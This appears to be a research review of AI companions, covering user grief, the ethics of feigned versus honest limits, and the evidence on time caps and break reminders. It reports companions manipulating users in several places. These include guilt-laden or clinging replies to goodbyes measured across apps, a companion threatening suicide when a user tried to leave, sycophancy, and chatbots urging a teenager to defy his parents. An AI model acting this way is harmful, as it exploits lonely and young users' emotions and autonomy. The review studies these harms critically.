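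The reviewers rated 13 of the 14 studies as high quality, but they scored each study by the standards of its own method. A careful set of interviews could therefore score well without showing what caused anyone's distress. The reviewers searched only for open-access papers and left out search terms such as "shutdown" and "model update", so they may have missed relevant work. De Freitas and colleagues' study of mourning is not among the 14.

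The review makes it reasonable to believe that some people grieve for AI companions, but it is much weaker evidence that the relationships had been bad for them. The 85-year-old widow would grieve for a companion that had made her happier, just as she would for a friend. Kelly and colleagues suggest that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws support, and may also be a consumer protection issue. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but leaves them exposed to the company's decisions.

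A campaign to save a companion doesn't prove that it was good for its users. GPT-4o's supporters miss its warmth, but seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse the model of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. To judge whether a bond with a companion was harmful, researchers would need to know how people were living before they lost it, including whether they slept, saw friends and had tried to stop using it.

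Losing a companion sometimes helps. In three of the studies that Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reviewed, some people turned back towards human company after a disruption. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) summarises a post by an isolated person who described about a year of addiction to AI. The bot then wrote something so disturbing that the person felt intense guilt and shame, and began to see the incident as a reason to stop.

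## Should an AI companion imitate human limits?

Companies update or shut down AI companions when it suits them, which can leave users without their companion. A designer could also make a companion unavailable at times for the user's sake, by having it act as if it gets tired, goes to bed or has other friends to see.

An AI companion can imitate human limits with a feigned limit or an honest one. "I'm tired, let's talk tomorrow" is feigned, because language models don't tire, while "This session ends at ten" is honest, because it states a fact about the product. Both end the conversation, but an argument for one doesn't always support the other.

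### Why a finite friend's attention matters

In *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* (Religion Unplugged, 2026), the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu discusses the film *Her*, whose hero is taken aback when his AI girlfriend says she loves more than 600 other people. Sanwoolu thinks he reacts this way because he judges her by human limits. Sanwoolu takes from Martha Nussbaum the idea that choosing one person to love means something because people cannot love everyone, and from Martin Heidegger the idea that attention matters because lives are short.

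Sanwoolu and John Symons call what a person gives up for someone else an "opportunity cost". If the clerk's friend spends Saturday walking with her, he can't spend it with his sick father. An AI companion gives up nothing to answer her, so Sanwoolu concludes that its attention means nothing.

This is a claim about value, so no experiment could refute it, but it may be too strong. A reply that takes no effort can't show the clerk that somebody chose her over other people, but it can still calm her down or give her good advice. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that an ideal friendship requires two people who care about each other for their own sake, which chatbots cannot do at present. But she also says that many human friendships are merely useful or fun, and that chatbots can be good in those ways too.

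In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, Helton (2026) argues that some bonds with chatbots are bad in themselves. In a "pseudo-friendship", a person tries to exercise her capacity for friendship, which involves giving and receiving care for its own sake. The attempt must fail because a language model can't care about her or receive her care. Helton compares her to someone who seeks knowledge through pseudo-science and fails, even if she enjoys it and reasons well elsewhere. The benefits of a pseudo-friendship, such as relief from loneliness, may still outweigh this harm.

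Helton objects to the absence of care, not the absence of limits, and does not predict that users will become worse at making friends. A companion that shut down at ten each night would therefore thwart its user just as much while it was available. Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill University, also focuses on care rather than limits. Demanuele (2025) reports in *AI in the friend zone* that Maclure told a panel in Toronto that a genuine relationship needs two conscious agents who recognise each other as worthy of care. Of these arguments, only Sanwoolu's treats finitude itself as a source of value, and Sanwoolu does not propose that machines should imitate it.

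The best case for imitation therefore depends on two predictions. Sanwoolu expects that constant availability could become the standard for a good partner, which no person can meet, and notes that people who are dating already tend to read a slow reply as a lack of interest. Tiberius worries about young people in particular, because a flattering chatbot that they can switch off whenever they like does not prepare them for friendship. If these predictions are right, a companion that sometimes acted tired or busy might keep expectations realistic and give its user some practice for friendship, even if its limits were simulated.

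### Does companion use change what people expect of others?

The best evidence on expectations comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it 12 times over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

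The difference in satisfaction is small, but the trial suggests how it might arise. People who used the neutral chatbot rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. People may have been comparing their friends with the chatbot. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that they would need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them.

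This supports Sanwoolu's prediction that AI can change how people see human company, but it points to a different cause. The two chatbots differed in how readily they affirmed the user, but they were available on the same schedule and neither remembered earlier conversations. A companion that agreed with everything the clerk said and then pretended to fall asleep could have the same effect. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be doing something unwise, where flattery is likely to matter most. The result compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that using AI is worse than not using it.

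*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some described changes in how they related to other people. One man who had created his companion came to want a human partner who was "a little more obedient". Another compared people unfavourably with Grok, which he regarded as a perfect model. One woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another, used to constant comfort, found it harder to comfort anyone else.

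Others said their companions had helped them in human relationships. A woman who had treated her Replika companion as a trial run arrived at college more confident and made friends she might have felt too awkward to approach. Another learned to tell a partner when she was upset instead of losing her temper later. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* were also divided. One thought the chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet expectations, while another practised romantic conversations with it and then confessed feelings to a crush.

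In most of these stories, people came to expect comfort, acceptance or obedience more than an answer at 2 a.m. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, comes closer to the worry about tirelessness. It describes an "ideal partner effect", in which the AI's constant attentiveness set a standard that human partners could not meet. But the women also noticed the AI's shallow memory and scripted replies, and kept adjusting what they expected from both the AI and human partners.

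Surveys can't settle whether such changes damage relationships. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, this use was associated with less stable relationships and poorer communication, but people in unhappy relationships have more reason to look for comfort elsewhere. The Replika trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* avoids that problem through random assignment. It found no significant effect on relationships, based on participants' own reports.

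A very affirming chatbot can probably make human company slightly less satisfying, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's tirelessness has this effect. A designer worried about users' expectations of other people would do better to make the companion disagree when it should than to make it unavailable at night.

### Care that does not run out

Tireless care is also valuable, and a limit reduces it. At the Toronto panel, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht replied to Maclure that human compassion has limits, while AI does not tire. He accepted that a machine without consciousness cannot be empathic, but found its ability to produce words that make people feel heard remarkable. He and Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the argument against frictionless AI, make an exception for people who have nobody else.

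Some users value a companion because they can't wear it out. A woman with depression and anxiety told interviewers for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* that her friends preferred her cheerful and that she didn't want to burden anyone with her bad moods. She could be honest with Claude. Another woman felt that she had done her socialising for the day without bothering anybody. If the companion pretended to tire, these women would again have to worry about exhausting someone. A fixed end time, such as ten o'clock, would give them less comfort but would not make them feel like a burden.

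The participants' relief doesn't prove they were right to keep things from people. One avoided boring her friends and family with her problems, but said she probably should talk to them more. Her friends might have been glad to be asked, and a companion could tell her that without claiming to be tired.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that human care runs out because governments have withdrawn money from mental health services and community life, and that companies sell companions to fill the gap. They also describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. This is a good reason to distrust the company, but a weaker reason to limit the companion, because a limit such as closing it at midnight would not restore the lost services.

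### Pretending to be finite

A pretended limit also lacks the value that Sanwoolu finds in real ones. When the clerk's tired friend stays on the phone for ten more minutes, he gives up sleep for her, but a companion that says it is tired and stays gives up nothing. If the clerk believes the companion, she is grateful for a sacrifice that never took place, and if she doesn't, the pretense adds nothing to the conversation.

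A real limit has the same problem. A company could make the companion's attention scarce by rationing each user's computing time, but the companion still wouldn't have chosen the clerk over anyone else. Sanwoolu's argument is a reason to value human friends, but it gives little support to limits of either kind on machines.

This objection doesn't refute the prediction about practice, since people can learn from a simulation. But it is unclear what a sleepy companion would teach. The clerk needs to learn that her friend has a life of his own and that his annoyance will pass. A companion that goes to bed at ten and wakes in a perfect mood would teach her neither. To be good practice, it would also have to act irritable, distracted or hurt, which carries its own risks.

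A user could, however, ask a companion to imitate human limits. Helton does not object to a shy person who rehearses conversations with a chatbot, because that person isn't attempting a friendship. A teenager could likewise ask a companion to play a friend who is too busy to talk, then practise taking it well. The teenager would know that the companion was pretending, so nobody would be deceived. This seems the most defensible form of imitation, but it is an exercise the user chooses and doesn't justify making every companion behave this way.

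### Adults can choose a companion that never tires

Choice also matters to the wider argument. One reader of Helton's post objected that it is wrong to block someone's path on the pavement, but not to tie someone's legs together if he asks. An adult who knows that a chatbot is not her friend, but talks to it as one to feel less lonely, is in a similar position to the person who asks to be tied. The reader suspected that something is still lost, but thought it might be the erosion of skills, which would make the loss another prediction to test.

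The argument from choice is weaker for a 14-year-old, and it doesn't favour endless availability for everyone. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what people want now and what they want to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. The woman who used Replika as a trial run had to put her phone in a drawer to stop herself texting it when she should have been studying, and she would have liked some help. Respecting her choice would mean letting her set a time when the app stops replying.

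A fake limit fits badly with this reasoning, unless the user has asked for it. A user who thinks the companion is really tired has not made a choice, because she doesn't know that the company decided when the companion would stop.

### Companions that need their users

Some people propose that AI companions pretend to be tired to end conversations. This works by persuading the user that the companion has needs, but companies already simulate needs to keep users talking.

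In the fullest early account, *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health written on a Replika forum between 2017 and 2021. Many users felt that Replika had needs they ought to meet. One felt guilty for neglecting their companion and imagined her sitting by the phone waiting. Another said a companion "began to cry" when told of plans to delete it. A third felt extreme guilt for having "raised" a depressed Replika through their own negativity, but could not delete it because it was a best friend.

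Laestadius and colleagues use the term "role-taking" for when a user considers what the companion supposedly wants before deciding what to do. They argue that role-taking distinguishes this kind of dependence from compulsive social media use, because users don't worry about a news feed being lonely. Some users put up with distressing conversations for the companion's sake, as people do in unhealthy human relationships.

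Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 of the posts, and positive ones in 144. But the researchers had searched for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicidal", so we can't infer much about Replika's users in general from these counts. Some people in the same forum credited Replika with helping them through suicidal feelings. Most of the users who struggled with loneliness said they had been lonely before they started using it.

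Companions built on newer models make similar demands. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which appears to describe the same 16 people as *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a student told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up comforting it. When another participant tried to leave a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another AI relationship.

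Meeting a companion's needs can be pleasant. Laestadius and colleagues describe a user who felt that they and their companion helped each other get through the day. If Li is right that the Canadian students missed the chance to give something back, a chatbot with simulated needs might offer that chance. But Monti et al. (2026) regard inviting or demanding emotional effort from people as a subtle form of dehumanisation when nothing can truly be given in return. De Freitas suggests that care for a companion may take the place of care for people, and that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable. He has not yet tested this, and a widow with nobody left to look after might lose little by caring for a companion.

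### What happens when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured simulated need when a user says goodbye, which is when it is most useful to a company. They had a language model hold 200 short conversations with each of six companion apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the reply.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none, showing that a companion can avoid such replies. Some of the manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed that the companion would suffer or described it physically holding the user back. These replies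 came after only four exchanges, so they can't have been a response to a long relationship.

The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 people, who each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

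| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
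| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. The hint worked by making people curious. The others provoked anger, and many people wrote back to object or to repeat that they were going. Still, 54% of those who answered the plea did so politely, and some participants tried to reassure the chatbot as they left.

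Expressing need was therefore the least effective of the five tactics at holding people's attention, and among the most likely to drive them away. This offers customers only limited reassurance, because the hint that held people longest did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that watched only for complaints would stop its companions from expressing need but let them keep using that hint.

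Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, which seems to contradict the Replika posts. This may be because people in the experiment had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter so early. In another experiment, they found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but they did not test whether the plea becomes more powerful after months. Simulated need probably has a stronger effect on someone like the Replika user who couldn't delete a best friend than these short experiments showed.

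None of this research tested a companion that says it is tired and ends the conversation. Such a companion would at least not keep people talking, but a user who believes it gets tired may also worry that she has kept it up too late, or check in the morning that it slept well. The evidence on simulated need makes this likely enough that developers should test for it before using feigned tiredness to protect users.

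### Absence that might end at any moment

The timing of a limit matters as much as its length. In the 1950s, the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner gave pigeons grain after an unpredictable number of pecks. The birds pecked fast and steadily, and kept pecking long after the grain stopped. They were used to gaps between rewards, so they couldn't tell another gap from the end of the grain, which a bird fed after every peck soon notices.

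A companion that slept at irregular hours could train its user in the same way. Suppose the clerk writes at 2 a.m. and gets no answer. She writes twice more, and the companion "wakes up" and comforts her. Next time she has a reason to keep writing, and a longer silence won't stop her, because the next message might get an answer. For someone already prone to hyperactivation, the silence itself would also be frightening.

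Researchers have not tested this with companions, and people understand schedules in ways that pigeons don't. But two participants in the interview studies described limits that rewarded persistence. One woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after an argument, and she had to win him back. This used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. Another woman confessed her love to a companion that gently refused her and told her to love someone in the real world. She kept pleading for three or four days, until it agreed to be with her. The refusals were presumably a safeguard, but she learned from them that the companion might give in if she persisted.

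Human limits are often irregular too. The clerk's friend might be awake at 2 a.m. one night and asleep the next, and a faithful imitation would copy this. An honest closing time avoids the problem if it is the same every night and users can't extend it by pleading. If the app gives five more minutes to anyone who asks three times, it becomes as unpredictable as a companion that imitates the friend's sleep.

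### Users who try to free their companions

Knox and colleagues point out a further risk of restricting what companions can do in order to make them more human. Users who discover the restriction may feel they ought to free the companion from it, and in doing so could remove safeguards that protect them from other harms.

The argument is speculative, but some users already think this way. Laestadius and colleagues found that some users saw their Replikas as fellow victims of the company and accused it of "lobotomizing" their friends. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a woman's AI partner on Claude began turning down intimate conversation after a safety update. The AI told her it couldn't promise to stay the same, because the company could alter it at any time. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who write instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour, or move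 it to another company's system.

Honest and feigned limits could both provoke this, and an honest one may even make the company's control more obvious. But a feigned limit also involves a lie. A user who finds out that her companion was never tired could reasonably wonder what else it told her was false, and she might also conclude that the company forced it to lie to her.

Knox and colleagues prefer limits that suit a machine. They suggest that a companion could mature, becoming more independent and encouraging less reliance. It could want long periods of downtime, or reach the end of a story in which it played a part. It might want a dignified, ceremonial ending once it no longer served a purpose for the user. Their most concrete example is the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner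 and left.

This idea is promising for stories that users know to be stories, but harder to apply to a companion that claims to mean what it says. Knox and colleagues argue that designers can freely define a machine's goals, so a desire to end could be authentic. But a sentence about wanting to rest is not evidence that a model wants anything. If the developer only trained it to produce the sentence, the desire to end is another feigned need, and an attached user might beg the companion to stay.

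A simpler approach would tie the end of the relationship to changes in the user's life. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* used her companion to recover from a breakup, then deleted the app about two months later because she was seeing friends and no longer needed the distraction. Another lost interest once his exams were over. A companion could help users notice such moments and make it easy to leave, without needing desires of its own. Many people would still return, as did five of the seven participants who broke up with a companion.

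### Honest limits can hurt too

A stated time limit, such as "This session ends at ten," avoids most of the objections to feigned tiredness. It doesn't imply that the companion has feelings, so the user has no reason to look after it. She can plan around the limit, or turn it off if the company lets her. But it still takes help away from people who need it, perhaps at the worst time. This objection is stronger for an isolated widow than for someone who could ring her sister.

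An honest limit can still hurt. One man found it very unpleasant when his companion suddenly reminded him mid-conversation that it was an AI. The woman whose companion told her to love someone in the real world felt rejected, even though it didn't pretend to be tired. In both cases the message came in the companion's own voice and interrupted something intimate. If the app announced a closing time before the conversation began, the ending might feel less like a rejection, though these interviews can't show that it would.

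An honest limit also needs an honest reason, and a company can't cite tiredness as a therapist can. It can say that long sessions cost it money, which is easy to check against its accounts. It can also say that it thinks people sleep better without a companion at 2 a.m., but it would need evidence that ending the conversation has that effect.

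## Do time caps and break reminders work?

Companies and governments have already put limits on AI companions, though most are weak. A break reminder tells people they have been talking for a long time but lets them continue. A usage cap sets a fixed limit on how long or how often a person may use a system. Adults mostly get reminders, while caps apply mainly to people under 18.

### Who has to stop, and when

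| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers it | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminder | Users generally | A long session | Yes |
| Character.AI's age restriction | Users the company believes are under 18 | Any attempt at open-ended chat | No |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | Three hours of continuing conversation | Yes |
| California's Adam's Law, from 2027 | Children, or everyone if the company does not check ages | A default time limit | Only if a parent changes the setting |
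| New York's 2025 companion law | All users | The start of a conversation, then every three hours | Yes |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Users of human-like AI services | Two hours of continuous use | Yes |

OpenAI introduced its reminder in August 2025. A pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can dismiss it with one tap. The following month, OpenAI began letting parents link their account to a teenager's and set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT.

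Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it capped open-ended chat for under-18s at two hours a day. It gradually lowered the cap and ended such chat for them by 25 November. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories with characters. The company estimates ages partly from how people behave on the app, so a 16-year-old the system mistakes for an adult faces no limit.

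The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law does not require the conversation to stop. Users injured because a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the bill was the first companion law with protections designed for minors.

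New York's law covers adults too, but its notice only has to say that the user isn't talking to a human. The payroll clerk would see that message if she lived in New York, but neither state would require her companion to suggest a break. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states with companion laws by September 2026, with nine of those laws due to take effect in 2027. All 12 states require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI, and some require them to repeat this during long conversations.

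SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, will replace California's rules for minors with stricter ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its requirements begin in July 2027. The California Senate describes time limits, a ban on notifications and restrictions on memory as default settings that only a parent can change. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. An adult could therefore face a default time cap on a service that doesn't check ages. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to some general assistants. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

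Besides the two-hour reminder, the draft from China's internet regulator required companies to notify users who showed signs of excessive dependence that they were talking to AI. It also forbade companion services from obstructing a user who wanted to leave, which would rule out many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

New York has since moved in a similar direction for children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from January 2027, companions talking to under-18s may not claim to have emotions or a real relationship with them, flatter them, or encourage secrecy. These rules restrict what a companion says at any time of day. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says some of the categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A time limit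 is much easier to enforce, which may be one reason legislators started with one.

### The closest evidence from chatbots

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned chatbot users to different hours of access, session lengths, reply delays or break reminders. The closest is a trial by Zhao and colleagues, which took AI assistants away from 306 ChatGPT users for two weeks and from another 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

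Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members met others in person more often. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although 183 of the 625 participants did not answer that survey. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

People who had been using AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more. This is some evidence against the reasoning behind time caps, which implies that people who lose the most time with AI should gain the most. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around AI. About 8% of those who described how their social lives had changed said they had turned to people for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. With a cap of two hours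 a day, people would still take most such questions to the chatbot.

Participants had also agreed to stop in return for $40 a week, and 81% of those who finished the two-week break complied fully. Someone who uses a companion for comfort at night might be much less willing to take part and might find the break harder.

Evidence on reminders is even more indirect. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings displayed alongside conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, cites research showing that interruptions can increase stress and effort, and computer security research in which people paid less and less attention to a warning they kept seeing. It recommends saving warnings for serious concerns, limiting repetition and letting users control how often warnings appear, whereas a law that requires the same message every three hours does roughly the opposite.

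### Limits on games and social media

China's gaming restrictions are the largest test of a legal time cap on any similar technology. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for no more than 90 minutes on most days, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change. Accounts became 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers did not interpret this as a meaningful change, because they had decided beforehand that only a doubling or halving would count.

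The records did not show players' ages, so the adults' data could have hidden a fall in play among children. Some companies may not have enforced the rule, and a child could borrow a parent's account. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a 14-year-old who actually has to stop after 90 minutes, though it is better evidence that passing a law doesn't ensure that players stop.

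Reminders that users can skip have also had little effect. In 2023 TikTok gave under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they could enter a passcode to continue. Internal TikTok documents reported by NPR in 2024 showed that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

People cut down more when they set the limit themselves. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on social media and other tempting apps. Over 12 weeks, people with the limit-setting app used those services 22 minutes a day less than people without it, or about 16% less. Many of them could override a limit once they reached it, as TikTok's teenagers could, but they had chosen their own limits, and changes took effect only the next day.

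Whether using less makes people feel better is a separate question. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt, Marx and colleagues asked 143 students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day or to use them as usual. After three weeks, the students with limits were less lonely and depressed. Much larger trials have found smaller benefits from stopping completely. In *The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than people who left for one week, on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

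These results suggest that a limit can reduce use if people want it or can't easily get round it, and that the average person gains little from using less. A small group of heavy users could still benefit a great deal.

### Why a conversation partner may be different

A companion can argue against a time limit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report about a 17-year-old with autism who talked to several companions on Character.AI. When he said his parents limited his screen time, one replied that they "didn't deserve to have kids", and others urged him to fight their rules. A video game may also tempt a teenager to break a rule, but it doesn't talk to him about his parents. A time cap on a companion would therefore work poorly unless the developer also controlled what the companion says about it.

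Being cut off can also be harder on someone talking to a companion than on someone playing a game. A player who runs out of time loses a match and can start another the next day, but the clerk could be left alone with her admission just after saying for the first time that she made the mistake on purpose. A ten-minute warning would help, as would a rule that lets her finish the exchange, though people who play games or scroll through videos seldom need either.

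Users may be less willing to replace a companion than a game. After Doubao ended its user-built agents, few of the posts that Ling and Zou followed were about switching to another AI service. A cap could therefore work better for people attached to one character, since no other app has their shared history, but the hours without the character could also be more painful. The clerk, however, mainly wants reassurance that she won't lose her job, which any assistant can give her.

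The people in the social media trials also had other things to do. A student who gives up an hour of Instagram might spend it with her flatmates, but a housebound man who loses an hour with his AI companion may spend it watching television, and nobody has shown that television would be better for him.

### Long sessions may be the wrong trigger

The American and Chinese reminders all appear after long periods of use. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, published in August 2026, gives a reason to doubt that long use is the best sign of a problem. The researchers asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 how they used chatbots and whether they felt dependent on them, and 74 said they did.

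| Measure of use | Correlation with feeling dependent | Typical answer, dependent group | Typical answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they used chatbots | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| How their use had changed over time | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| How long ago they started | 0.21 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |
| How long each session lasted | 0.17 | Same as the others | Same as the dependent group |

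Only the first two met the study's threshold for a meaningful difference between the groups. The same survey asked how 15 chatbot features affected people's use. Constant availability tended to increase use in both groups, with no meaningful difference between them. The groups differed meaningfully on only one feature, which was how the chatbot validated or supported their thoughts and feelings.

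Frequent users were more likely to call themselves dependent partly because many participants, when asked, defined dependence as using a chatbot constantly. The groups did not differ in the same way on stricter signs of dependence, since both tended to deny that they had tried and failed to cut down or that chatbots had damaged their relationships. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship, and many worried about schoolwork or losing the ability to write code. The study is therefore about general reliance more than emotional dependence, and the researchers say it does not yet justify changing the law.

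Even so, a three-hour trigger can miss heavy use that is spread across the day. Suppose the clerk opens her companion 20 times a day and asks about the payroll error for eight minutes each time. That comes to two hours and 40 minutes, so she would not see a reminder even if the app added her visits together. Someone who spends one Sunday a month in a four-hour fantasy story would see it every time. SB 243 also does not define how long a pause ends a "continuing" conversation, which could let a company restart the clock whenever a teenager closes the app.

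Attachment can also grow without long sessions, as it appeared to in Kirk and colleagues' trial of short daily conversations. Long sessions are sometimes a sign of serious trouble, as with the teenager who spent 89 hours on Character.AI in a week. That teenager would have been due about four reminders a day, and the fourth seems unlikely to have helped.

A better trigger might be how often someone comes back in a day, or a sharp rise compared with that person's usual use. A company could count visits without storing what anybody said, so this would be possible even for children whose companions have no long-term memory under Adam's Law. The app could then pause briefly before opening. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied such a pause in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. Over six weeks, 280 people abandoned 36% of their attempts to open social media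 and other chosen apps after seeing the pause, and they made fewer attempts as time went on. The study compared people with their own earlier behaviour, so some of them might have cut down anyway.

Measuring how often someone uses a companion can also produce false alarms. A man who checks 20 recipes a day is not in trouble, and someone caring for a dying parent may have good reason to write more this month than last. If the trigger was wrong, a pause of a few seconds would be a minor inconvenience, but a lockout could do them serious harm.

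### Who would a cap hurt?

A cap is hardest on people who have the fewest alternatives when it takes effect, such as the 85-year-old widow and the Therabot users who wrote at night because they couldn't sleep. A fixed cap sets the same limit for them as for the clerk, so it could do more harm than good overall even if it helped her.

The usual reply is to make an exception for emergencies. Tobey and colleagues found that all 12 state laws require chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to help, so companies already need systems that could support such an exception. Oregon's law also requires further intervention, based on clinical expertise, if someone keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. Adam's Law requires the company to respond to a credible and imminent threat by either alerting a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

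An exception for suicidal users would not help the man with insomnia or the clerk, who are miserable but not suicidal. Widening it to include anyone in distress would exempt many of the conversations the cap was meant to shorten. It could also teach people that sounding desperate brings the companion back, a problem Linehan tried to avoid with her rules about phone calls. The app could instead keep offering crisis contacts and a short exercise for getting through the night, while ordinary chat stays unavailable until morning. Nobody in danger would then face a blank screen, and claiming to be in danger would not reopen the chat. The widow would still lose company she enjoys, so this doesn't answer the objection on her behalf.

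Another objection is that people will move to a service with fewer rules. California's proposed standard for websites would make this harder, because it would not accept a user's own word about their age. But some companies may prefer not to serve teenagers, since, as Eichen and Leong point out, a company that identifies and excludes minors escapes nearly all of the other requirements. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he feared it might lead to a total ban for minors, who he thought needed to learn how to use AI safely. Teenagers whom careful companies turn away could end up using a careless one, or an unsupervised model on a home computer.

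Laws that cover many apps leave users fewer alternatives, and switching is hard for anyone attached to a particular companion. It is unclear whether most users would switch, but companies could help to find out. Character.AI's restriction affected many teenagers within a month, and a survey of where they went would provide evidence.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeated reminders that a companion is not human may do little for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot, because they already know what it is. Some confide in it because it isn't human and they expect it not to judge them. For an isolated person, being told again that the only one who listens isn't real could deepen the loneliness. They based this on related research and called for studies of when such reminders help and when they hurt, so the harm is plausible but untested. The man who disliked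 his companion's sudden reminder that it was an AI is only one case, and his discomfort doesn't show lasting harm.

Disclosure still matters for people who are confused about what they are talking to. A company could use a permanent on-screen label for this, so that a reminder to take a break after three hours doesn't also tell users that they are talking to a machine. SB 243 currently puts both messages in one notification. Separating them would be easy to test by giving half of users the combined notice and the other half only the break suggestion.

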